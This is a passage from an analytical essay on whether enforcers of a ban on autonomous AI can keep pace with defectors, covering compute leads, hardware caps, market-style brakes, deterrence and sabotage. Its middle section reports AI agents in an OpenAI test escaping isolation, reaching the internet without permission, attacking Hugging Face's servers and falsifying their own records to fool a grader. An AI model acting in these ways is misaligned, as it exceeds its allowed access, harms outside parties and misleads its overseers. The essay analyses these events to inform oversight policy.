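There is better evidence that small developers gain less than large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from language models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, but at small scales they could account for less than 100-fold. Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as training runs grow, above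 all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

A 100-fold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a defector with little compute would wait more than 16 years for a 1,000-fold gain. But the experiments used very small models, and the paper extrapolates the results across about five orders of magnitude to large training runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for such an effect in data on published models and found it negligible. The slow rate also applies only to defectors who train from scratch, and those who can download a model have little reason to do that. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that capabilities are spreading rapidly from large systems to compact ones that run on consumer devices. Training a compact model may take too little compute to fall under rules such as the European Union's, which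 apply above a set amount.

### Why the lead can last and still not protect

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The *access effect* lets more people reach a given level of performance, because it costs less. The *performance effect* lets everyone do more with the compute they already have. In 2017, training a system to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, and anyone still willing to spend $1,000 could train a better system.

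Enforcers who get the same gains therefore keep their relative lead. If the supervisor has 110 times the trading firm's effective compute and new algorithms make both sides 6 times more efficient, the ratio is still 110. It may grow, because large developers have increased their spending faster than others and no longer publish most of their methods. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, the same algorithm also helps the larger side more. The monthly doubling in the earlier table reduces R only to the extent that the defector's gains come from private discoveries or extra machines that the enforcers can't match.

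A relative lead matters less once performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and a better one is now hardly more useful. If software for spotting hidden transactions reached a similar ceiling, the firm's tools for hiding them could catch up with the supervisor's tools for finding them. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the larger side could still defend itself by running more copies or faster ones. That works for enforcers until the extra copies produce more cases than their people can review.

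A lead of any size may fail against a capability that is dangerous in itself. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, someone designs a toxic agent with a weaker model, and even a very capable protein-prediction system might not easily find a cure. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that even human-level assistance could let people outside governments acquire some biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Enforcers have to prevent the first use of such a capability, and a million times the defector's compute may not help them do that.

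The enforcers' lead still gives them time to build defences or restrict the materials a weapon would need, because the largest developers usually discover a dangerous capability before anyone else can obtain it. On the figures above, they could have several years if defectors have to train the capability for themselves, but only about four to seven months if it soon appears in open-weight models. In cybersecurity, that may already be too short. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a June 2026 warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that nobody can now keep powerful offensive tools out of the hands of malicious users.

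### When the defector is a state

With equal software, the enforcers can have 110 times a defector's compute only if the defector holds less than 1 per cent of the world's total, even if they command all the rest. For a lead of 5,000 times, the defector's share has to be below 0.02 per cent. A criminal group or a trading firm would normally fall below these limits, but a major power would not.

If a state has a tenth of the enforcers' effective compute (R = 10), the contest formula with k = 1 and m = 2 gives enforcers running autonomous AI a 99 per cent chance of winning, and hybrid enforcers with an elevenfold handicap about a 45 per cent chance. With equal compute, autonomous enforcers would win half the time and hybrid enforcers less than 1 per cent of the time.

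R can also fall below 1. The five companies that own 71 per cent of the compute in Epoch AI's data are all American. If the United States defected and took control of all of that compute, everyone else together would have about 0.4 times as much. Ownership is only a rough guide to control, though, because a government can seize any data centre on its own territory.

A state is unlikely to be far behind in software either. In April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. A state also has less need to hide, since it can run autonomous AI within its own borders, protected by its army. Detecting the defection earlier helps the enforcers little if they cannot act on it.

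One advantage of states as opponents is that there are few of them. Herd thinks a handful of governments with superintelligent systems could survive alongside one another for a time, as nine countries have so far done with nuclear weapons, but not indefinitely unless they find better ways to coordinate. Against a state, the enforcers would have to rely on deterrence or on an agreement that the state prefers to keep. Either could work with an R near 1, because the enforcers wouldn't need to defeat the state.

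## What cybersecurity shows about supervised defenders and autonomous attackers

The earlier calculations assumed response times of one month to a year. Cybersecurity can provide some real response times, because defenders who must approve their AI's actions already face attackers whose AI acts without approval.

### Who keeps a person in the loop

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 274 papers on AI agents in cybersecurity. These agents are language models that plan a task, use software tools to carry it out and adjust their next step to the result. The survey sorts 47 systems built only for attack and 35 built only for defence into four levels by how much each may do without a person's approval.

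| Level | What the system may do | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give recommendations only | 0 | 5 (14.3%) |
| 1 | Assist a human operator as a copilot | 3 (6.4%) | 15 (42.9%) |
| 2 | Carry out parts of the work, with approval at critical points | 5 (10.6%) | 10 (28.6%) |
| 3 | Plan and act from start to finish with little or no human intervention | 39 (83.0%) | 5 (14.3%) |

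Level 3 is roughly autonomous AI, and the lower levels are human-AI hybrids. The levels measure how much authority the AI has, not how capable it is. A Level 1 copilot and a Level 3 agent may run on the same model and differ only in whether a person approves each action before it happens. A defender could therefore reach Level 3 by no longer requiring that approval.

The survey also reports that 85.7 per cent of defensive systems keep some form of human approval, compared with 17.0 per cent of offensive ones. These figures contain no information beyond what is in the table, because the survey counts every system below Level 3 as having an approval step, even one that only gives advice.

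Shahriar and colleagues attribute the difference to caution, not weaker technology. A defensive agent that wrongly disconnects a server harms the organisation it works for, whereas an attacking agent that crashes a computer loses one target. In the survey, 27 papers cover detecting an attack and only 6 cover responding to one. Fully autonomous response is uncommon because isolating a machine or cutting a network connection can itself do serious damage. Enforcers would have even more reason for caution before seizing someone else's data centre.

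A survey of research prototypes cannot show how attackers and defenders work in practice. Researchers who test an attack inside a sealed network risk little by letting it run unsupervised. A criminal group might keep a person in charge to avoid attracting attention, and a company might let software block suspicious logins without publishing anything about it. The comparison also leaves out systems that serve both attack and defence. The survey does cite a study of working security teams by Singh and colleagues, which found that the teams used language models mostly as assistants. That finding fits the pattern for defenders, but it is not evidence about real attackers.

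The levels also don't measure how long approval takes, so a system that waits ten seconds for an answer and one that waits a weekend are both at Level 2.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had disabled some of the models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack, but it had not intended them to attack anyone outside the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were in contact with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They gained administrator-level control over several groups of Hugging Face's servers and copied private data and source code. Hugging Face found no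 sign that they had altered the public models and datasets it hosts.

All times below are in UTC. Most come from OpenAI's technical report, but the time of the attackers' last action comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Event | Date and time | Time since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face's servers | 11 July, 04:38 | 0 |
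| Agents first run their own commands on those servers | 11 July, 16:07 | 11 hours |
| Attackers' last recorded action | 13 July, 14:14 | 2 days 10 hours |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July | 5 days |
| OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert | 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI begins to stop the test | 19 July, 17:37 | 8 days 13 hours |
| OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 9 days |
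| OpenAI discloses its role | 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI shuts down a remaining version from the main model's family | 29 July | 18 days |

The agents went from running commands on one server to administrator-level control in less than 13 hours, between Saturday afternoon and early Sunday morning. To prevent that, Hugging Face would have needed someone able to recognise the attack and respond that night.

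### What detected the attack and what ended it

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to software that uses a language model to separate real warning signs from daily noise. It doesn't say exactly when this happened, but it was published on a Thursday and put the detection "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July, two days after the attack began. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises the company's later report, says that several monitoring systems picked up signs during the attack, but nobody connected them in time and the alerts did not get the priority they deserved. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

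Hugging Face's security team then cut off the attackers' network access, and the last recorded action came on Monday afternoon. About 91 per cent of the actions recovered from 11 July onwards had taken place before Monday, according to noze's daily counts. METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on Sunday and could not establish why, so the defenders deserve only part of the credit for the response time of two and a half days. If the runs had continued, the agents would have had another day at full strength.

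On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity by agents inside the company's own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. Staff stopped the test and the next day found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When they contacted Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up, so the two companies were probably investigating the same attacker. OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

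AI helped the defenders most after the attack. Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face writes that this let it "match the adversary's speed", but that is true only of the analysis, because the theft had already happened.

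METR's three investigators also depended on AI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, and they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Investigators who have to work this way can still make the final judgement themselves, but they have to base it on AI summaries.

### Where OpenAI's time went

OpenAI began to stop the agents 205 hours after the attack on Hugging Face started, and five and a half hours after the alert. By this count, software that replaced the staff at the alert and acted instantly would have shortened the response by less than 3 per cent. Detection caused nearly all the rest of the delay.

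The result looks quite different if the earlier warnings count. In late May, according to OpenAI, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the response in July did not know how significant this was. On 26 June, agents took administrator control of an internal system, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff correctly traced the activity to the agents in the test and advised that the test did not need to stop.

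The matter did not come up again until an outage on 4 July. On 5 July, nearly nine days after the takeover, responders discovered it and disconnected the system. They had a rebuilt system running early the next morning, and testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

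If we count from the takeover on 26 June, OpenAI needed almost 23 days, and for about 22 of them it already had an alert that pointed to the right agents. Staff read the alert in time but made the wrong decision, so the human handicap here was more in accuracy than in speed. An automatic system set to stop anything suspicious would have ended the run on 27 June. It would also have ended harmless runs that looked similar, and whether that is acceptable depends on how many there are. Stopping one run might not have been enough anyway, since the repair of 5 July kept the agents off the internet for only about two days.

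OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. A separate automatic monitor now reads the reasoning that agents write down as they work, and OpenAI claims that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI makes that claim in hindsight, and an earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. On 27 June, they did not act on an alert.

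### What a delay of days costs

These response times can replace the assumed ones in the formula for the starting lead. Enforcers who need 110 times the defectors' effective compute at the moment of confrontation, against defectors who double every month, would have to start with slightly more:

| Response time | Measured from the start of the attack to | Starting lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 days | The attackers' last action | 116 |
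| 8.5 days | OpenAI stopping the test | 131 |
| 18 days | The shutdown of the remaining model version | 160 |

At this rate of growth, the main danger is what the defector can do during the delay, and 13 hours was enough to take control of another company's servers.

Defectors who recruit may also grow faster than the assumed monthly doubling. The first message on the agents' main channel was sent on the evening of 8 July, and by the afternoon of 11 July about 700 agents were taking part in the attack, which is equivalent to doubling every seven or eight hours. If a defector's effective compute grew at that rate, it would increase about 200-fold in the two and a half days before Hugging Face's attackers fell silent, and enforcers would need a starting lead of around 22,000.

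But the recruits did not add any computing power. OpenAI had started all these agents on its own machines, and it launched more on 10 and 11 July. This kind of growth has to stop when there are no agents left to recruit. A defector who could win over AI systems run by other people might achieve a short burst of such growth, which would make the first days of a defection much more important than the formula suggests.

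OpenAI's resource lead over the agents was about as large as a lead can be, since it owned the hardware they ran on and could switch them off at any time. It still took more than eight days to do so, because compute doesn't help enforcers stop a defector they haven't noticed or have misjudged.

### How well the case fits enforcement

Real enforcers would have less evidence than OpenAI had. The agents ran on OpenAI's machines, so it had records of their actions and reasoning. Some of the agents tried to falsify their own records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. But they were trying to fool the test's automatic grader, and OpenAI saw little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The agents also revealed themselves by attacking another company. Enforcers would have neither source of evidence if a defector kept its software on its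 own premises and attacked nobody.

However, OpenAI was running a test that it believed it had sealed off, not looking for defectors. An enforcement body dedicated to finding runaway agents would probably not have dismissed the alert of 27 June. OpenAI's later changes should also shorten its response time. The figures therefore indicate how long a capable but unprepared organisation takes to respond, and they come from two incidents in the same company. They also rest largely on the companies' own accounts. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where it notes otherwise.

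SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises scepticism about the whole story, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. It argues that the techniques were ordinary and only the autonomy was new, and that the strongest models solve only about 10 to 20 per cent of the tasks in hacking benchmarks such as ExploitGym, the one used in OpenAI's test. But OpenAI's figures show that, over many attempts, its models have solved 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (78 per cent) at least once. For an attacker that can keep trying, that rate matters more than the success rate of a single attempt.

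A defector does not need a brilliant model if software can succeed by applying thousands of ordinary techniques over a weekend, so the fact that the techniques are ordinary is less comforting than it sounds.

### Whether AI helps defenders more

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says defenders would gain more from AI than attackers if AI reliably performed the protective tasks that currently overwhelm defenders, and if defenders kept up as attackers found new weaknesses and tactics faster. Defenders could then exploit their ability to delay and obstruct an intruder. CSET considers this advantage far from guaranteed.

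The evidence on reliability is mixed. Shahriar and colleagues report that RepairAgent fixed 164 software defects at low cost, but that even the best repair agents rarely succeed when tests check both that the repair blocks the attack and that the program still works. Other agents did badly when researchers asked them to find malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints. Enforcers would have to do a similar kind of search, so this result qualifies the earlier conclusion that AI is better at searching than people are. AI finds a stated fact quickly, but it may still need a person when nobody can say in advance what the evidence looks like.

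Attackers can tell more easily than defenders whether they have succeeded, since a break-in either works or does not. In an experiment by Fang and colleagues, a single agent exploited 87 per cent of a set of recently published software flaws for about $8.80 each. A human expert would cost an estimated 2.8 times as much. For flaws that nobody had yet published, a team of agents called HPTSA cost about $24 per success, against an estimated $75 for people. ARTEMIS, another team of agents, beat nine of ten professionals on a real network of about 8,000 computers. It cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for human testers.

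In these comparisons, autonomous AI cost about a third as much as people. The comparisons do not measure H, because the people worked without such agents. One of the ten professionals still outperformed ARTEMIS, and a professional who directed ARTEMIS might have done better than either did alone.

AI attackers have shown less ability to stay hidden than to find and exploit weaknesses. In the survey, 52 papers cover finding weaknesses and 50 cover exploiting them, but only 2 cover keeping access to a system and 3 cover smuggling data out. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that researchers avoid these subjects partly on ethical grounds and that current models struggle to stay hidden for long. If the second reason is right, Herd's scenario of an AI that hides until it has outgrown everyone else depends on the skill for which there is least evidence. But a shortage of papers is weak evidence that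 AI attackers can't stay hidden, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack went unstopped for two and a half days without being especially careful.

Defenders may also get the best models first. A developer can use a new model to search its own systems for weaknesses before anyone outside has it, and OpenAI is now building tools to do this regularly. OpenAI also reported flaws its agents found to the maker of the affected software and helped check the fixes, which benefits other users of that software. But those with first access to a powerful model are also the first exposed to it, and in July the most active attacker was a model that only OpenAI had. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack without that model, using one that anyone can download, which suggests that investigators don't always need tools as good as the attacker's.

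Removing people from defence also creates risks. CSET warns that AI components are often vulnerable themselves and could concentrate too much information or control in one target. It also warns that a system without manual controls may be less able to withstand an attack. An intruder who took over an enforcement body's autonomous AI would gain the AI's powers.

The defenders' strongest advantage in July was that they controlled the machines involved. Hugging Face could close the weak points, rebuild its servers, replace its passwords and disconnect the intruder without asking anyone's permission, and OpenAI could shut down every machine the agents used. Enforcers have the same advantage when a defector attacks them, but not when they search for a hidden system, because the defector owns the machines, keeps the records and decides who may connect.

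## Ways to enforce without matching the defectors' speed

Enforcers searching for a hidden system don't control the machines it runs on, but they can arrange some control beforehand, while the chips are still coming out of a handful of factories. Preparation doesn't require people to think as fast as machines, and it can raise R by limiting defectors' compute, shorten the response time T, or change what the two sides are contesting so that a smaller M is enough.

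### Limits on hardware

Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, whereas AI chips are expensive and hard to make. One company, ASML, builds the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of them. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) therefore proposes restricting AI by limiting the computation it uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty, written at MIRI, that would set much lower limits and be led by the United States and China. Both proposals measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

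| Rule | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of older models |
| Training reported or approved above | 10^25 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Cap on running a system | 10^20 FLOP per second | None |
| Closer checks on clusters above | 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Main method of checking | Remote permission built into the chips | Inspectors on site |

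When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, nobody had trained a model with 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP is below what several existing models used. They set it that low because nobody can tell what a model will be able to do before training it.

Both sets of caps aim to prevent superintelligence, so the trading firm could run its software with no human involved and stay under all of them. Aguirre deals with autonomy separately, by making developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable. The caps would help enforcers of a ban on autonomous AI mainly by limiting how large an offender could grow.

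That ceiling could greatly reduce the lead enforcers need. Suppose inspectors find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, so a defector has to stay at that size. Enforcers with equally good software who need 110 times its compute would need 1,760 H100-equivalents. These would cost about $55 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, $500,000 for 16. Because the defector's hardware could not grow, the required starting lead would stay near 110 however long the search took, rather than rising to about 5,000 for a six-month search. It could still rise if the defector improved its software privately.

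Aguirre describes several ways to build the checks into the chips. A trusted station can send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within a millisecond proves that the chip is less than about 150 kilometres away. Designers can limit the size of a cluster by making each chip connect only to chips on an approved list. A chip can also require a new licence after a set amount of work, so enforcers can stop a system by withholding the next one.

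If an AI system needs a new licence every hour to keep running, an investigator can stop a suspect system within an hour, wherever it is, by refusing to renew its licence. But someone still has to suspect the system, because software that renews licences automatically will also renew an undetected defector's. Having a person approve every renewal would make every lawful user wait.

Scher and colleagues rely more on on-site inspections. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every cluster above the limit into declared facilities and submit a register of its chips. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days, and moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

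As of October 2026, no international agreement caps AI training or requires countries to register their chips. Researchers disagree about how soon one could be enforced. Aguirre thinks the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version, similar to those that let an owner remotely lock a stolen phone, though he expects robust versions to need new hardware. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues considered remote checks immature. A chip's owner could decline to install the necessary update, and inspectors cannot check a chip they have not found. The group saw no feasible option except moving chips into monitored facilities or destroying them.

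Caution about locks on AI chips seems justified when the opponent is determined. Such a lock has to withstand the chip's owner, who may have years and a laboratory to break it, whereas a phone lock has to stop a thief who wants to resell the phone quickly.

The treaty also leaves existing chips in use, which shortens the time a government would need to break out of it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if countries dismantled their chips and chip factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They kept the chips because they thought a treaty that preserved today's AI services would be easier to agree on.

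### Brakes set in advance

Stock markets already use automatic rules to stop machines that act too fast for people. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reconstructs what happened.

At 2.32 pm, with the market already falling, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell at great speed. These firms soon began passing the contracts back and forth, and in 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Because the fund's program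 tied its selling rate to volume, heavy trading made it sell faster.

The contract lost more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in it for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared. Prices then stabilised and began to recover, though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. People had written the safeguard's rule beforehand, so none of them had to act at machine speed.

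Many individual shares kept falling after the futures recovered. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator agreed to cancel those trades. Market-wide circuit breakers had existed since 1988, but Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told the Senate that the Dow Jones index's fall of 9.16 per cent was too small to trigger them.

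Regulators first added a five-minute pause for any large company's share that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, in May 2012 the agency approved a further mechanism that blocks trades in a share after a large, sudden price move. It also lowered the falls that trigger the market-wide circuit breakers from 10, 20 and 30 per cent to 7, 13 and 20 per cent, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*.

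This kind of brake cuts T from hours to seconds. It also removes much of the human handicap, because nothing gets worse while a person considers the case. Enforcers could attach such brakes to bank transfers, rented computing or a data centre's network connection. If the trading firm's software suddenly started moving money to 50 new accounts, the bank could hold the transfers until an investigator had looked at them. The brake applies a fixed rule and makes no plans, so it is not autonomous AI.

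False alarms limit how sensitive the brakes can be. Suppose a brake checks 1,000 data centres every hour and wrongly stops a data centre in one of every 10,000 checks. That would cause 876 false stops a year. If each lasted 48 hours while investigators reviewed it, the data centres would lose about half of one per cent of their working time. A society might accept that loss for data centres that train AI, but not for those that hospitals rely on.

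Several brakes can also interact badly. In 2010, many trading firms' own systems paused automatically, as designed, and some firms then withdrew from the market, which left few buyers for certain shares. Prices broke down again on 24 August 2015, and Pollackov, an executive at an investment firm, partly blamed the failure of mechanisms meant to prevent volatility. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

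The exchange's brake worked because every trade in the contract had to pass through the exchange. A defector that runs its system on its own machines and power supply may never pass through a point that the enforcers control. A defector that knows the thresholds for tripping a brake can stay just below them, or trip it deliberately to stop everyone else. Nobody can undo the release of a weapon, either, the way the exchanges could cancel absurd trades that evening.

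### When defection does not pay

Enforcers may not need to win if potential defectors expect to lose more than they gain. Let p be the chance of being caught, F the penalty and G the gain. Defection doesn't pay when

p × F > G

Suppose the trading firm's owners would earn $10 million by unbundling, but the supervisor would confiscate their $30 million firm if it caught them. They will obey if the chance of being caught is more than one-third. The supervisor's chance of winning was about 77 per cent, so the expected penalty is about $23 million, more than the $10 million gain.

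The contest formula requires a margin (M) of only about 0.7 for a one-third chance, compared with 10 for a 99 per cent chance. Deterrence lowers M without any improvement in the supervisor's tools. The speed of the firm's software also matters less, because the owners make their choice before any contest begins.

The owners must believe the threat, the supervisor must be able to prove who is responsible, and the owners must have something to lose that they can't move abroad. If they have only $30 million, a $300 million fine deters them no more than a $30 million one. The same calculation applies to someone thinking of evading Bostrom's tax on outsourcing.

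It changes when a defector expects to win outright, because a winner pays no penalty. If victory is worth V to the defector and it gets nothing otherwise, defection doesn't pay when

p × F > (1 − p) × V

Suppose a group values control of the world at 100 times everything it could lose. The enforcers then deter it only if p is above 100/101, or about 99 per cent, which brings M back to 10. If the ratio is 10,000, M is 100. A fanatic who doesn't mind punishment has an F of zero, so no threat works and the enforcers have to win.

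An AI system that pursues its own goals could be just as hard to deter. Deleting one copy does it little harm if other copies survive, and a system whose developers are about to replace it may have almost nothing to lose. The earlier estimates of M still apply to such defectors.

### Sabotage before a project is finished

States may also be tempted to use AI to dominate their rivals. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the rivals would disable such a project before it was complete, and that expecting this sabotage gives each state less reason to try. They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in it.

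A state could escalate its attacks in steps, starting with espionage and then moving to covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often or quietly spoiling a training run. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so the victim may not realise it has been sabotaged. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power stations, then physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

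Defending a large project against all of this would be difficult. Above-ground data centres cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and insiders and hackers would remain a threat afterwards.

Sabotage favours a slow enforcer because large projects take months or years, which gives humans time to decide. It lowers M, since the attacker needs to find only one serious weakness, and it raises R by slowing the defector's growth. If a defector doubles every month, an attack that sets it back three months reduces the starting lead the enforcers need by a factor of eight. For a six-month response, that lead would fall from about 5,000 to about 620.

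However, unbundling gives saboteurs very little to attack, because the defector already has the software. Sabotage can delay a rival that is still building a stronger system, but the owner of a finished system can copy it to other sites.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than the name suggests, because a missile launch is unmistakable, while a training run that could produce a dangerous system may look like any other from outside. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend inspections so that states don't attack data centres that only serve customers, and they list setting clear thresholds as one of the hard problems. A government that expected an attack might hide its project or rush it, which would make accidents and mistaken strikes more likely.

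Other proposals from 2025 cast further doubt on relying on sabotage. Scher and colleagues warn that governments may build large secret AI facilities as they recognize the stakes, and saboteurs cannot attack facilities they have not found. They would still let treaty members disrupt a dangerous project, but they put diplomacy and sanctions first. Aguirre observes that attempts to stop major powers from developing a technology they strongly want have a poor record. When such powers have held back, as with genetically engineered soldiers, they did so by choice.

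Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a moratorium without verification or the threat of force as ineffective. The MIRI draft includes both, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the threat of sabotage can keep the peace without a treaty. Even proponents of relying on sabotage do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they accept that it requires some control of hardware to keep large numbers of chips away from extremists and rogue states.

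### Cheaper training, scattered chips and great powers

The biggest threat to hardware limits is progress in training methods, which reduces the computation needed for a given capability. If that computation falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues regard as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Their draft treaty therefore also bans research into better training methods. They think this ban can be enforced through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. But private software research leaves few traces, so this ban may be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce.

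Cheap training would also leave saboteurs without large targets and give the enforcers more people to deter. If 10,000 groups could build a dangerous system and one in 1,000 did not care about punishment, no penalty would stop ten of them. Cheap training would weaken brakes the least, because they respond to what a system does, not to what it cost to train.

A defector can avoid the limit on clusters by keeping 16 chips in each of 100 flats. The MIRI draft treats the chips as one cluster if they work together, and it also limits their combined memory to make training across several sites harder. These rules would do less to stop 100 copies of a finished system that exchange only occasional messages. The defector would have 1,600 H100-equivalents, and enforcers who had to confront all of them at once would need 176,000.

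But scattering chips also gives inspectors more chances to find some of them. If inspectors have an independent 1 per cent chance of finding each of 100 flats within a year, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. Finding one helps deter defectors if it leads investigators to the owner, but it does not stop the copies running in the other 99.

Smuggling on a larger scale could defeat the hardware limits altogether. Suppose 61,000 H100-equivalents went missing, which is 1 per cent of what the five largest developers used at the end of 2025. Running at full speed in one place, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than five hours and 10^27 in a little over six months. A register covering 99 per cent of the chips would therefore still leave a serious danger, which is why Scher and colleagues want governments to track down existing chips as well as new ones. But 61,000 chips in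 one building would use so much electricity that a smuggler would find it hard to hide them, and saboteurs could then target the building.

A great power that defects already has the chips, can expel the inspectors, and controls any brakes on its territory. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China are the first members of the council that approves special inspections, and the council acts only by consensus, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each gather its own intelligence on the other.

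Deterrence and sabotage suit this case better, because a state has much to lose and its largest data centres are hard to hide. But Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who see defeat by a rival as intolerable might accept a risk above 10 per cent of losing control of their AI. Such a government might also accept the risk of sabotage. It could also strike back at the enforcers' data centres, which are as exposed as its own.

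## Whether enforcers must take the humans out of their own tools

Enforcers whose capability margin, R/H, is below the required ratio M can try to raise their resource lead R, lower M or reduce the human handicap H. If they have done all they can about R and M, only H remains, and the surest way to reduce it is to unbundle their own tools. An enforcement body would then have to break its own rule to enforce it. The argument runs as follows:

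1. Hybrid enforcers win reliably only if R/H is at least M.
2. Against some defectors, R/H is below M.
3. The enforcers cannot raise R enough.
4. They cannot lower M enough.
5. They cannot reduce H enough while people still make decisions.
6. They must therefore unbundle or accept defeat.

The argument is strongest where a single loss would be irreversible. Elsewhere, odds like the financial supervisor's 77 per cent against the trading firm may be good enough. Enforcers have the most difficulty raising R against a great power and lowering M against a fanatic whom no threat deters.

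Where people add nothing but delay, unbundling brings H down to 1, but the enforcers still need R to be at least M. If M is 10 and H is 11, hybrids with a lead of 110 or more already have a 99 per cent chance without unbundling. With a lead below 10, unbundling improves the enforcers' odds but still leaves them short of 99 per cent. It therefore determines whether they reach 99 per cent only when the lead is between 10 and 110.

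The weakest premise is that H cannot fall enough while people still make decisions. H falls gradually as people hand over work to AI, so enforcers can hand over some and keep the rest. In attribution, where people working with AI still seem to do better than AI alone, removing the people would raise H.

### The case for removing the humans

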